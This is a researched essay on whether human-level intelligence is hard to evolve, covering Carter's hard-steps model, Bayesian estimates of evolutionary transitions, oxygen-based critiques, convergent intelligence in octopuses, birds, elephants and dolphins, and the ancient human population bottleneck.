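The gaps between random points on a line all follow the same probability distribution, and so does the gap between the start of the line and the first point. This first gap is longer than a fraction *x* of the line only if all five points fall in the remaining 1 − *x*, which has a probability of (1 − *x*)⁵. For six million years out of 5.5 billion, *x* is 0.006/5.5. The chance that the last gap is that short is 1 − (1 − 0.006/5.5)⁵, or about 0.5%. It would be 0.2% with two hard steps in total and 1.1% with ten.

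Upright walking, toolmaking, larger brains and language therefore cannot all have been hard steps, and probably no more than one of them was. The short time between the first hominins and modern humans is compatible with one hard step, because the wait for that step would have begun when the previous hard step happened, perhaps more than a billion years ago. But it does limit how many unlikely events an engineer might have to reproduce.

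One important exception comes from *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022), which added catastrophes to the model, each of which could wipe out earlier progress and force life to repeat it. One version had six hard steps, each of which would normally take a thousand times a planet's habitable lifetime. When catastrophes threatened the early stages about a hundred times per habitable lifetime, or once every 55 million years on Earth's scale, the vulnerable steps clustered tightly. Planets that took longer between those steps had nearly always lost the earlier ones. Evolutionary dead ends had a similar effect.

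Two hard steps could therefore fall within the hominin period if hominins who had taken the first step were likely to lose the resulting ability within a few million years. Small populations of early hominins may well have been that vulnerable. The 0.5% figure is based on the assumption that an ability, once it had evolved, was fairly unlikely to be lost.

### From hard to astronomically rare

Carter's argument does not show how far the intrinsic time exceeds a planet's lifetime. The size of the gap matters because the galaxy would be full of intelligent life even if it evolved on only one in a hundred habitable planets. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the rates of four transitions that humans needed and whose probability scientists know little about: the origin of life, complex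 cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language.

They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a "prior" that gives a weight to each possible value before the evidence is considered. The method then adjusts these weights according to how well each value predicts the evidence. For the expected time of each transition, they used a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range. An expected time between 1 and 10 billion years, for example, gets the same weight as one between 10 and 100 billion. The shortest time they allowed was about as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, and the longest was 10¹⁹ years. A little over nine of the 24 tenfold ranges between these limits lie beyond the Earth's habitable lifetime, so each transition started with a nearly 40% probability of being a hard step.

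For their main calculation, they assumed that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. They dated the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion and human intelligence to the present.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then had to correct for selection. Suppose each transition takes a trillion years on average. Under an ordinary calculation, it would be extremely unlikely that all four happened on Earth in under five billion years, so such long times would be rejected. But nobody exists to record the dates on planets where a transition failed to happen. They therefore divided the probability of the Earth's dates by the probability that all the transitions happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The result measures how typical the Earth's dates are among successful planets.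 As with the fourth and fifth locks, once the expected times are very long, making them longer hardly changes the result. Without the correction, the model makes it almost certain that all the transitions would happen within 100 billion years.

The table gives their results for the chance that a planet like Earth completes all the transitions in time. Each entry is the probability, under the model, that this chance is higher than the level shown. At a chance of one in 10¹², they would expect about one success among all the stars in our galaxy.

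| Transitions included | Above 1%, before the dates | Above 1%, after | Above 1 in 10¹², before | Above 1 in 10¹², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The dates clearly lower the odds that intelligence evolves easily, because a transition that took a billion years on Earth is unlikely to take a million on average. But they fit an expected time of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10¹⁸ years, so the weight on astronomical rarity comes from the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how much the prior would have to change to alter the result. To reach even odds that a planet like Earth has better than a 10% chance of producing intelligence, someone who counts all four transitions would have to assume at the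 outset that none takes longer than about 4 billion years on average. They regard that limit as unreasonably strict.

They allow enormous times because a transition may require many separate things to come together by chance. If it needs 40 features, each as likely to be absent as present, only about one combination in a trillion will work. But natural selection can accumulate the features one at a time if each is useful when it appears. Eyes would be improbable as a single accident, yet they evolved dozens of times because every intermediate stage was an improvement. Biologists disagree about whether complex cells and language also arose by useful stages. Anyone who thinks they did has a good reason to choose a shorter maximum time, and would find intelligence much less rare.

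The astronomer Charles Lineweaver objects, in the journal *Inference*, that these transitions are events in our own ancestry, and that nothing suggests life elsewhere would go through them. He compares the calculation to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation that began around 1400, to estimate when it will happen on other planets. Lineweaver expects human-like intelligence to be very uncommon, so he objects to the method more than the conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answer him by arguing that if there were much easier routes to intelligence, most observers would have arisen by one of them, and we should expect to find one in our own past. This argument assumes that humans are typical observers. They also report that their result reverses under the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours worlds with more observers, though they find that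 assumption hard to accept for other reasons.

### Was the Earth simply not ready?

Carter could think of no reason for a long delay on Earth, so he dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues, a team of geobiologists and astronomers, reply that Earth's history suggests several possible reasons. The best known is a lack of oxygen, which was almost absent from the air for the first half of the planet's history and came close to its present level only about 400 million years ago.

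| What needs the oxygen | Minimum, as a share of today's level | When the air reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1% to 1% | disputed, but not before 2.4 billion years ago |
| Permanent human settlement | 53% to 59% | reliably, 400 to 420 million years ago |
| Open fires | about 88% | at around the same time |

The figure for human settlement comes from the highest altitudes where people live permanently. On this evidence, humans could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, however easily brains evolve. Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. In their view, each new kind of life appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and humans came late because the conditions they needed came late. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a disproof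 of it.

A lack of oxygen explains the absence of intelligence in Earth's first four billion years better than it explains the delay over the last 400 million. If the air remains breathable for another billion years, the period in which humans could have lived is about 1.4 billion years long, and they appeared a little under a third of the way through. If suitable air had been enough to produce intelligence within ten million years, intelligence would have evolved long before the dinosaurs. Carter's argument can therefore be applied to this shorter period. It still counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, but the timing fits well with an expected wait of several hundred million years, which is much too short for a hard step.

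Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea. They assumed that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, and that vertebrates could not live there until oxygen rose, which they dated to 800 million years ago. These assumptions made faster rates much more probable, but over 60% of the probability stayed on rates that give a planet less than one chance in 10¹² of producing intelligence. Here too, the dates do not rule out very long waits, and much of the probability assigned to those waits comes from the prior.

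The argument by Mills and colleagues also requires that the rise of oxygen was likely. They argue that once bacteria had evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, a breathable atmosphere was bound to follow eventually. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes work that makes this less certain. Horne and colleagues modelled the supply of phosphorus, a nutrient that limits how much oxygen microbes can produce, and found that the earlier this photosynthesis began, the longer the air took to fill with oxygen. In some runs with a very early start, it never did. If oxygen-rich air is a lucky outcome, then Carter's hard steps remain but are geological rather than biological, as Mills and colleagues accept.

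Catastrophes might also have delayed intelligence. One proposal is that bursts of radiation from exploding stars repeatedly reset life across the galaxy until the bursts became less frequent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found that this fits the record poorly. Such bursts would mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, so they cannot explain why complex cells took over a billion years to appear in the sea. Fossils also don't show animals repeatedly evolving large brains and then being wiped out.

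### Does happening once mean being unlikely?

Defenders of hard steps also point out that some of the proposed steps seem to have happened only once. All complex cells descend from one ancestor, as do all animals. They argue that an easy step should have happened repeatedly.

Mills and colleagues give several other reasons why a step might look unique. One is that some lineages may have taken the step early, then died out and left no trace. *Paulinella*, an amoeba, became able to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium about 100 million years ago. The ancestor of plants and algae had done so separately more than a billion years earlier. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If the same thing had happened a billion years ago and the lineage had died out, biologists would almost certainly believe that the step had occurred only once.

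When something arises once in evolution, its success may also prevent it from arising again. Established organisms take the food and space that a poorly adapted newcomer would need. Sometimes they also change the planet. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and later filled the air with it. So the fact that something arose only once does not show that it was nearly impossible.

These explanations weaken the inference that a step must have been improbable if it happened only once, but they do not show that any of the steps was easy. The case for the hard-steps model therefore depends mostly on timing.

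### Was *Homo sapiens* a hard step?

Human intelligence appears on every published list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed, but they doubt that it belongs there, mainly because its ingredients are widespread among animals. Crows and octopuses use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and many species solve problems or learn from one another. If humans differ from other animals only in degree, there may have been no single improbable event.

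Mills and colleagues also suggest that human-like intelligence evolved several times among hominins or other primates, and that our ancestors eliminated their competitors. Neanderthals might be an example, though archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans drove them to extinction. Finally, Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no evidence we could recognise.

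The point about ingredients is fair, but common ingredients can still form a rare combination. Watson treats the whole combination of traits that separates people from their closest relatives as the unlikely step. He sees no fundamental reason why some other animal could not have acquired that combination at any time in the past 500 million years, but apparently none did.

Neanderthals are weak evidence that human-level intelligence evolved twice. They and modern humans share an ancestor within roughly the last million years, and that ancestor may already have had most of what such intelligence requires. Neanderthals would count against a hard step only if their lineage had taken that step separately from ours. The lack of evidence against a lost civilisation is not evidence that one existed.

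Human intelligence could still have been likely, given a few hundred million more years of large animals living on land. Because we have only one case, we can't infer from its timing whether such intelligence usually takes a billion years to evolve or a trillion. Evidence from other animals can narrow this down more than timing can, because it shows how far other lineages have evolved toward human intelligence and where they stopped.

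### Fewer hard steps, with long delays between them

Luck and slow geology can both help explain why intelligence arrived late. In his 2025 paper, Watson adds delays to the hard-steps model. After a hard step, the planet may need hundreds of millions of years to change before the next one becomes possible. He estimates that oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved, and that at least a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the changes that preceded large animals.

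To include the delays, Watson subtracts them from the habitable lifetime, spaces the steps evenly over the remaining time, and then adds the delays back. If *t* is the habitable lifetime and *D* is the total of all delays before the last step, the last of *n* steps should come at (*nt* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). Watson assumes that humans arrived 80% of the way through a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years. Without delays, the best fit is four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit is between two and three. One of these is human intelligence, which leaves one or two earlier steps. His preferred candidates for those are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells.

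The limit on recent steps still holds after this change. If three hard steps are spread over the remaining 4.2 billion years, the chance that the last two fall within 6 million years of each other is about 0.4%.

Complex cells may be the weaker of Watson's two early candidates for a hard step. He notes that they appeared fairly soon after oxygen did, and asks whether they were so unlikely. The case for doubt has since grown. Donoghue and colleagues report that the palaeontologist Emmanuelle Javaux has described what appear to be complex cells in Australian rocks hundreds of millions of years older than the previous record. If she has identified them correctly, the wait for complex cells was short, which is possible for a hard step but more likely for an easy one.

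Hanson defends the older model in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues that he updated in February 2025. He grants that each great change in the history of life might have happened only once conditions were right. But he thinks this cannot explain why the gaps between the changes are roughly equal and similar to the time that the Earth has left. Random hard steps produce this pattern automatically, just as the successful lock-picker tends to have about as much time left over as each of the hardest locks took. Without hard steps, Hanson considers the pattern a remarkable coincidence.

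He is right that the coincidence needs explaining, but it may be smaller than he suggests. Mills and colleagues put the gaps between five candidate steps at 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, and a geological explanation could plausibly produce gaps of that size. Planets cool over billions of years, which affects the volcanoes and continents that help to control oxygen. Stars like the Sun also age over billions of years. It is less surprising for two slow physical processes to have similar timescales than for mutations in a brain to have the same timescale as a star. The list of candidates also partly reflects the theory, because writers looking for evenly spaced steps have tended to leave out events that cluster.

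Hanson's other objection is that the sky looks empty. He estimates that a civilisation that spreads visibly across space arises only about once in a million galaxies. If our evolution required no hard steps, something else must make such civilisations rare. It could be a feature that a planet either has from the start or never acquires, such as the right mass or composition. It could also lie ahead of us, if technological species nearly always destroy themselves or never spread. Mills and colleagues say little about this in their model, but they point out that searches for alien technology have covered very little of the sky. That explains the lack of radio signals better than it explains why we don't see the civilisations Hanson describes, which would be large enough to notice without a careful search.

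### What astronomers and biologists could find

The two models imply different atmospheres on other planets. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, telescopes may find planets with air like the early Earth's, rich in carbon dioxide and perhaps methane, but almost never one with plenty of oxygen made by living things. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, and signs of technology should be common on the oldest.

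Oxygen alone would not be conclusive evidence of life, because sunlight can split water vapour and leave oxygen behind on a lifeless planet. Watson therefore recommends looking for methane as well. The two gases destroy each other, so finding both would mean something was constantly replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected this combination when it flew past Earth in 1990.

Planets around red dwarfs offer another test of the hard-steps model. These small, dim stars can shine for about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as the Earth will be habitable. Under the model, the chance of completing *n* steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, so completing two hard steps would be 40,000 (200²) times more likely on a planet that stayed habitable for that long. Nearly all observers should then live near red dwarfs, unless something makes those planets unsuitable. Because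 humans live near a yellow star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that red dwarf planets are at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life. If astronomers find that many of them have stable atmospheres and mild climates, that would be strong evidence against the model.

Discovering that life began independently on Mars or one of Jupiter's moons would show that life begins fairly easily. So would producing life in a laboratory by a route that could have been common on the young Earth. Fossils of complex cells from a separate lineage would show that complex cells also evolve fairly easily.

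Most of these discoveries would concern the early steps. Finding a planet with oxygen and methane would remove photosynthesis from the list, but human intelligence could still be as improbable as Carter believed. To test that step directly, we would need to find signs of technology elsewhere, or animals on Earth that independently evolved intelligence close to ours.

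## Has anything close to human intelligence evolved more than once?

No other living animal has human-level intelligence, but some of our distant relatives make tools and solve unfamiliar problems. Scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether such animals show that evolution tends towards minds like ours. By then, astronomers had begun to listen for radio signals from other planets and wanted to know how likely it was that anybody was sending them.

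The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson thought it very unlikely that anything like a human exists elsewhere. In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), he argued that humans are the product of a long chain of events, any of which could have gone differently, and that extinct species never evolve again.

The biologist Ernst Mayr put numbers on this argument in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one of them founded a civilisation. High intelligence appeared in only one of the 60 to 80 major groups of animals, in a single order of mammals. Eyes, by contrast, evolved separately dozens of times. Mayr could think of only two explanations. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

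Sagan, an astronomer, replied that Simpson had estimated the chance of finding humans on other planets, when the search was for any creature able to build a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. Evolution might produce such a creature by many routes, so the chance that at least one succeeds could be substantial even if each is very unlikely.

If each of Mayr's 50 billion species had an independent one-in-50-billion chance of founding a civilisation, about 63% of planets with that many species would produce at least one. But nobody has measured that chance, and it could be far lower, because only a planet with a civilisation has anybody to count its species. Sagan complained that Mayr generalised from Earth's failed species but ignored that Earth, the only inhabited planet we know, did produce a technological species.

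### Is there a trend towards intelligence?

Sagan also believed that fossils show an overall trend towards intelligence. His evidence came mostly from Harry Jerison, who measured the brain cavities of fossil skulls and compared brain size with body size. On Jerison's graph of the past 200 million years, relative brain size rises steeply towards the present.

Lineweaver (2007) argued in *Paleontological Tests* that this rise comes from choosing to plot the feature in which humans are extreme. A graph of nose length along an elephant's ancestry would also rise towards the present, but nobody would conclude that evolution favours long noses. In most of the groups on Jerison's graph, relative brain size stayed about level after they split from our lineage. The exceptions were birds, dolphins, and the group that includes hoofed mammals and carnivores.

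Lineweaver adds that if human-like intelligence were generally useful, it should have evolved separately on isolated continents. Marsupials had Australia largely to themselves for tens of millions of years, but none evolved to make tools and build a civilisation.

In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. He argues that something like a human was bound to evolve. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, although their common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. Sabre teeth evolved in cats and also in a separate group of South American mammals. Conway Morris also points out that new organs often reuse old parts. Lens proteins first did other jobs in micro-organisms, and many components of nerve cells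 appeared in single-celled life. Losing one evolutionary step would therefore seldom prevent the outcome.

He even thinks that humans could have evolved without the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Mammals were already diversifying, and a cooling climate would have favoured warm-blooded animals. In his view, the same outcome would have come about without the extinction, but about 50 million years later.

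Conway Morris has good evidence that evolution repeats itself, but the repeated evolution of eyes and sabre teeth does not show that something which evolved only once was inevitable. He also believes that we are alone in the galaxy and that a real gulf separates human minds from those of other animals. He calls these paradoxes, but both are what we would expect if human-level intelligence were hard to evolve. The biologist Richard Dawkins took a middle position in an exchange with the writer Michael Shermer in Scientific American. He agreed that if humanoids were close to inevitable, they should have evolved more than once on Earth. He took their failure to do so as a sign that they are fairly improbable, which is a much weaker claim than that they are unique in the universe.

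### Clever animals on distant branches

The best test of these positions is how close other lineages have come to human intelligence. The earlier a lineage split from ours, the less of its intelligence it can have inherited from our common ancestor.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Neurons | Design of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | about 600 million years ago | about 0.5 billion | Most neurons are in the arms |
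| Raven | about 320 million years ago | about 2.2 billion | Clusters of neurons without mammal-like layers |
| African elephant | roughly 100 million years ago | 257 billion, with 5.6 billion in the cortex | Nearly all neurons are in the cerebellum |
| Bottlenose dolphin | about 85 million years ago | no agreed figure | Large, thin and heavily folded cortex |
| Human | | 86 billion, with 16 billion in the cortex | Thick, layered cortex |

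**Octopuses.** Our common ancestor with the octopus was probably a tiny marine worm, so almost everything that makes an octopus clever evolved separately. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one while untrained octopuses watched. When the watchers faced the same choice alone, they consistently attacked the colour they had seen the others attack, and they learned faster than the trained animals had.

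Watching may only have drawn the octopuses' attention to one ball, which is simpler than copying an action. Wild octopuses also have little chance to learn from their elders, because most live alone and die within a few years, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch.

**Crows and parrots.** Chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, and an African grey parrot called Alex learned to count and identify objects. Simone Pika and colleagues made the most direct comparison with apes in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). They adapted the tests that Herrmann and colleagues had given to children and apes, and used them on eight hand-raised ravens. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities, working out causes, learning from others and communicating, but worse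 on spatial tasks. Eight hand-raised birds are a small and unusual sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the old belief that birds act mostly by reflex.

*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) provides part of the explanation, based on neuron counts in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and contains about 3.1 billion neurons. These birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain, which handles learning and planning.

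Dense packing does not fully explain how ravens could match chimpanzees on these tests, because a chimpanzee still has roughly 13 times as many neurons as a raven. If ravens really do match them, either the tests miss much of what chimpanzees can do or the total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence.

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) notes that the elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has fewer neurons.

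Joshua Plotnik and colleagues (2011) tested whether elephants understand that they need a partner. They threaded a rope around a sliding table that held food, so that two elephants could bring the table closer by pulling both ends at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope slipped out. When the researchers released one elephant up to 45 seconds before the other, the first learned to wait for its partner. One young female learned to stand on her end of the rope and let her partner do all the pulling.

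**Dolphins.** A bottlenose dolphin's brain is slightly heavier than a human's. In 1984, Louis Herman and colleagues reported teaching two dolphins small artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of sounds. Word order changed the meaning. For the dolphin Akeakamai, the gestures for "person surfboard fetch" meant she should take the surfboard to the person, while "surfboard person fetch" meant the reverse. Both dolphins usually responded correctly to new sentences.

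All these lineages can learn flexibly, although their last common ancestor with us had a small brain or perhaps no proper brain. Good memory and problem-solving therefore seem to evolve repeatedly once animals have nervous systems. The evidence that tool use evolves repeatedly is nearly as strong, since it appears in primates and in some crows, octopuses and dolphins.

### Similar circuits from different embryos

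Separate species can both be intelligent because they inherited the same trait from a common ancestor. Anatomists disagreed for decades about whether this is true of birds and mammals. Mammals reason with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that birds lack. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains in the 1960s. He found circuits like those of the neocortex in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from a lizard-like ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the ridge grow from different regions, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

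Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues published new evidence on this dispute in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (*Science*, February 2025). They recorded when and where neurons form in the embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. The adult animals have circuits that do equivalent work, but the neurons in them formed at different times and in different regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compared the result to the wings of birds and bats.

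Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, sorted individual brain cells by the genes active in them. Birds, mammals and reptiles shared most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. But their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged outside the hippocampal regions. It seems evolution can build much the same circuit from different cells.

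These results favour separate origins, though Karten was right that the adult circuits are alike. They make it less likely that crows and apes both depend on one lucky circuit inherited from a common ancestor 320 million years ago. They do not show that reasoning evolved twice, since the animals studied, such as chickens and mice, are not known for it.

### Language, accumulated knowledge and technology

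Herman's dolphins could follow a simple grammar, but no nonhuman animal has been found to use an open-ended language of its own. Conway Morris notes that even the cleverest animals never hold a conversation, and that birdsong has some similarities to speech but is not equivalent to it. He also warns that animals raised among people do noticeably better on tests than their wild relatives. Some of the intelligence researchers measure may therefore depend on human teaching.

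Animals learn from one another. Sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney have learned to lift the lids of household bins. Barbara Klump and colleagues (2021) collected reports from residents and found that the habit had spread from three suburbs before 2018 to 44 by the end of 2019. It reached neighbouring suburbs first, as it would if the birds were copying each other.

Some animals can even learn from others what they would probably not have invented themselves. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a puzzle box that they had to open in two steps, with a reward only after the second. Bees left alone with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding them for the first step as well, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them.

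An animal evidently doesn't need a large brain to learn a skill too hard to discover alone. But the bees needed human trainers to start the tradition, and nobody has found an animal population that keeps adding to its skills as people do. A species that doesn't build on its skills in this way can remain clever for a very long time and never develop technology. Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years but have not built radio telescopes.

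Other animals can have the precursors of human abilities that Mills and colleagues find and still achieve far less than humans. If knowledge builds up only when language and accurate copying are both good at the same time, a species could have a little of each for millions of years and gain almost nothing from the combination.

### Did luck come before the branches parted?

Lineweaver's strongest objection to the evidence from convergence is that the lineages shared most of their evolutionary history. Life is about 4 billion years old, and the animals that separately evolved complex eyes had the same ancestors until about 500 million years ago. He compares them to inventors working in the same workshop with the same tools. Humans and dolphins both inherited neurons, a head, a small brain and the genes that control its growth.

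There is direct evidence for such shared tools. In a third *Science* paper from February 2025, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that help control the development of the neocortex or its counterpart in birds.

We cannot learn how likely neurons were to evolve by comparing clever animals on Earth, because all of them have neurons. Suppose that the first neuron was an accident that happens on only one living planet in a billion. Octopuses, crows and dolphins could all still become clever on that planet, which would make intelligence seem easy to evolve, even though almost every other planet would have no intelligent life.

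The objection limits what convergence can show but doesn't make it worthless. Lineweaver attributes the convergence of dolphins and humans to their shared history. If he is right, large brains evolve fairly easily once animals have inherited the necessary traits from that history. Octopuses extend this conclusion further back in evolutionary history than any other case, because they inherited so little of the vertebrate brain plan. The probability of the steps before the first animals with nervous systems remains an open question.

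### Could a crow's brain simply grow?

Even if clever animals evolve often, they may reach a limit well below the human level. Natural selection could remove that limit in some lineages just by enlarging the brain, but not in all.

In parrots and songbirds, as in primates, the number of neurons grows in step with brain weight. If a macaw's brain had 86 billion neurons, as a human's does, at its present density, it would weigh a little under 600 grams, less than half as much as ours. But a whole blue-and-yellow macaw weighs only about a kilogram. A bird with such a brain would need a much larger body and would probably be too heavy to fly, so it would have to live on the ground. No known lineage of large flightless birds has evolved a brain like this.

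*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds may also need more neurons than mammals for the same computation, because they lack the pyramidal neurons whose long fibres connect distant parts of a mammal's cortex. On that view, a bird with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human has, would still not match human intelligence.

In most other mammals, as in rodents, larger brains have larger and more sparsely packed neurons. This helps explain why an elephant's cortex is bigger than a human's but has only a third as many neurons. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the human number. Researchers dispute the counting method, but if the estimate is right, having as many cortical neurons as a human does not by itself produce human-level intelligence.

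Bodies and ways of life matter too. Whales and dolphins have no hands and cannot light a fire under water. Octopuses have dexterous arms but very short lives. Elephants have trunks, long lives and close families, so it is less obvious why they have not evolved something closer to human intelligence. Such explanations are easy to invent after the fact, so they deserve less trust than the neuron counts.

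### Did humans keep everyone else out?

Perhaps other species would have reached human-level intelligence if we had not done so first. Sagan suggested that a slightly more capable species may eliminate its competitors. He compared this to the European conquest of the Aztecs, who might have built radio telescopes within a few centuries or millennia if the Europeans had left them alone. Mills and colleagues call the same idea "pulling up the ladder". If an ape population with better tools began to spread out of its forest today, it would soon run into farms and roads.

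Neanderthals are the usual example of such competitors, but they were too closely related to us to count as a second origin of human-like intelligence. They had children with *Homo sapiens*, and most people alive today have some Neanderthal DNA. Denisovans, another extinct group known mainly from DNA and a few bones, also interbred with our ancestors. If our species wiped these groups out, it removed populations that shared most of our evolutionary history.

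Pre-emption by humans explains why a second technological species is unlikely to appear now, but it explains much less about why none appeared earlier. *Homo sapiens* is a recent species and reached Australia only within the last 70,000 years. Dolphins had large brains for millions of years before any hominin could have interfered with them, and humans still have little presence in most of the deep ocean.

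The idea does weaken the popular argument that human-level intelligence is rare because humans are the only technological species on Earth. The first such species on any planet will find no others there, however easily they evolve, so its being alone is poor evidence of rarity. Better evidence is how many clever lineages had appeared, and failed to go further, by the time one succeeded.

### How many clever species should get stuck?

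In an online exchange about AI, two writers tried to estimate how many species become "pretty smart" for each one that reaches human-level intelligence. One thought many would get stuck at that earlier stage. He could imagine elephants, whales, crows and octopuses becoming as clever as dolphins, but found it hard to picture any of them developing a culture that builds on itself.

The other replied that if so many lineages get stuck, humans arrived suspiciously early. Suppose that about three lineages, including our own, have become pretty smart in the last 100 million years. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and the rate holds, there will eventually be about 30.

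If the last step to human-level intelligence is extremely unlikely, then on the few planets where any lineage takes it, that lineage is about equally likely to be any of the 30, so the chance that it is among the first three is 10%. If instead each clever lineage has a one-in-three chance of taking the step, the chance that at least one of the first three succeeds is about 70%. Our arrival among the first three therefore favours the hypothesis that the step is easier by about seven to one.

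"Pretty smart" is vague, and parrots, seals, tigers and extinct giant mammals might all qualify. Even if 30 lineages have qualified so far, we should expect about 300 in total, so humans are still in the first tenth. The larger count does change the meaning of "easier", because the evidence now favours odds of around one in 30 over much longer odds. That means 29 out of 30 clever lineages might stop short of human-level intelligence, which is close to what the sceptical writer believed.

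The calculation is fragile because it assumes that clever lineages will keep appearing for a billion years. A shorter future would make humans look less early. In a related calculation that counted years instead of species, the advantage was ten to one, but it fell to about four and a half to one when the calculation allowed for a 20% chance that the opportunity would end within 100 million years. Fossils also reveal little about behaviour, so there may have been many clever animals before the ones we know about.

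The starting point matters most. Humans came late if time is measured from Earth's formation, as in Carter's argument for hard steps, but early if it is measured from the appearance of clever animals, as in this argument. Both arguments could be right if the unlikely events happened long before brains existed.

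## How easily is human intelligence lost?

A species with human-level intelligence can die out, forget what its ancestors knew, or raise children without the language and teaching they need. All three losses can make intelligence look fragile, but they have different causes. An asteroid could kill everybody on Earth. A group that forgets how to make boats still has the brains to learn again, and a child who never acquires language may live next door to people who could have taught it.

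### Every other hominin is extinct

Several other kinds of hominin were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago. *Homo erectus* survived in Java until roughly 110,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. The Neanderthals made complex tools and had brains as large as ours.

The extinctions of other hominins seem like weaker evidence that intelligence is easily lost when we compare them with the extinctions of other animals. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted longer. If our own species drove the Neanderthals out, they died from competition with another intelligent hominin, so their extinction is little evidence that intelligence is useless.

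Large brains need a lot of food, especially in childhood. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated that at about age five the brain uses energy equal to two-thirds of the body's resting needs, compared with a fifth in adults. If the benefits of thinking no longer outweighed the need for this extra food, natural selection could shrink the brain again. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 400 cubic centimetres. Some researchers think it descended from *Homo erectus*, in which case its brain had shrunk by more than half. Others trace it to an earlier hominin whose brain was already small.

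Large-brained animals also breed slowly. Klotz cites research by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning. But among birds, species with relatively larger brains have lower death rates. A large brain can therefore help an animal survive while making its species slower to recover from a disaster.

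### Did human ancestors nearly die out?

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, estimated that our ancestors came very close to extinction, with only about 1,280 breeding individuals alive at any one time from roughly 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. Popular Science's *An ‘ancestral bottleneck’ took out nearly 99 percent of the human population* gives the initial loss as 98.7%.

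Geneticists can estimate past population sizes because a small population leaves its descendants with less variety in their DNA. Hu and colleagues used genomes from 3,154 living people to count how many genetic variants occurred once in a sample, how many twice, and so on. Their computer program, FitCoal, then searched for the history of population sizes that best explained the counts.

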